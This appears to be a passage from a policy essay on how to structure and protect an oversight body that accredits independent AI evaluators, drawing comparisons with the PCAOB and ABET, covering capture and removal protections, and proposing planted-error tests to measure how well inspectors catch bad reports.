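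Exactly two of the five members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board must be current or former certified public accountants, so the board has expertise without an accountants' majority. An AI oversight body could similarly reserve two of seven seats for people with recent experience at a lab or an evaluator.

Governments can also misuse an oversight body, for example by denying a license to an evaluator whose reports embarrass them. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body might sit outside government, like ABET, a nonprofit that accredits engineering degrees. This would protect it from political pressure and public-sector salary limits, but would make it harder for voters to remove bad leaders.

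Fixed terms protect the members of an oversight body only if officials can't dismiss them early. PCAOB members serve five-year terms, and the SEC, which oversees the board, originally needed a good reason to remove one. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010, and in 2021 the SEC removed the board's chairman. Sharing the power to appoint members also limits one official's influence. A governor who fills one of seven seats each year appoints a majority in four years, but only two members if the governor and the legislature take turns.

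Capture by one school of thought is harder to prevent because everyone involved may be sincere. Kalkar and colleagues report a warning by researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology that evaluators and lab staff often share friends and ideas about risk, which could create a "monoculture". Most US frontier-model laws and bills concentrate on catastrophes. In Illinois, that means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Suppose Lab A's model helps criminals steal $5,000 from each of 100,000 people through phishing. The losses would total $500 million across thousands of incidents, so they wouldn't count as a catastrophe.

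This focus makes sense because courts and customers can respond to ordinary fraud but may get no second chance after a disaster. Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to examine everyday harms as well, but two of the four run a forum for testing AI in everyday use, so they have their own interest in the matter. Elected lawmakers are better placed than either group to decide which harms to cover. The oversight body could then publish its reasons whenever it approves or rejects an evaluator, or leaves out a risk someone asked it to consider. It could also include people who disagree about which risks matter most, although Kalkar and colleagues admit that there is no established way to measure ideological conflicts.

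Someone outside the body should review its work. Connecticut and a University of Connecticut institute will evaluate the state's pilot, and the institute will report to the legislature. But the evaluation is due by the end of 2028, 15 months after the pilot starts, so there may be few finished verifications to examine.

An outside reviewer could also measure how often inspectors catch errors by planting some in the files they examine. The calculation above assumed that inspectors recognize half of bad reports, but a real oversight body wouldn't know its rate without such a test. If inspectors found only five of 20 planted errors, the body would have to train them better or inspect twice as many reports.
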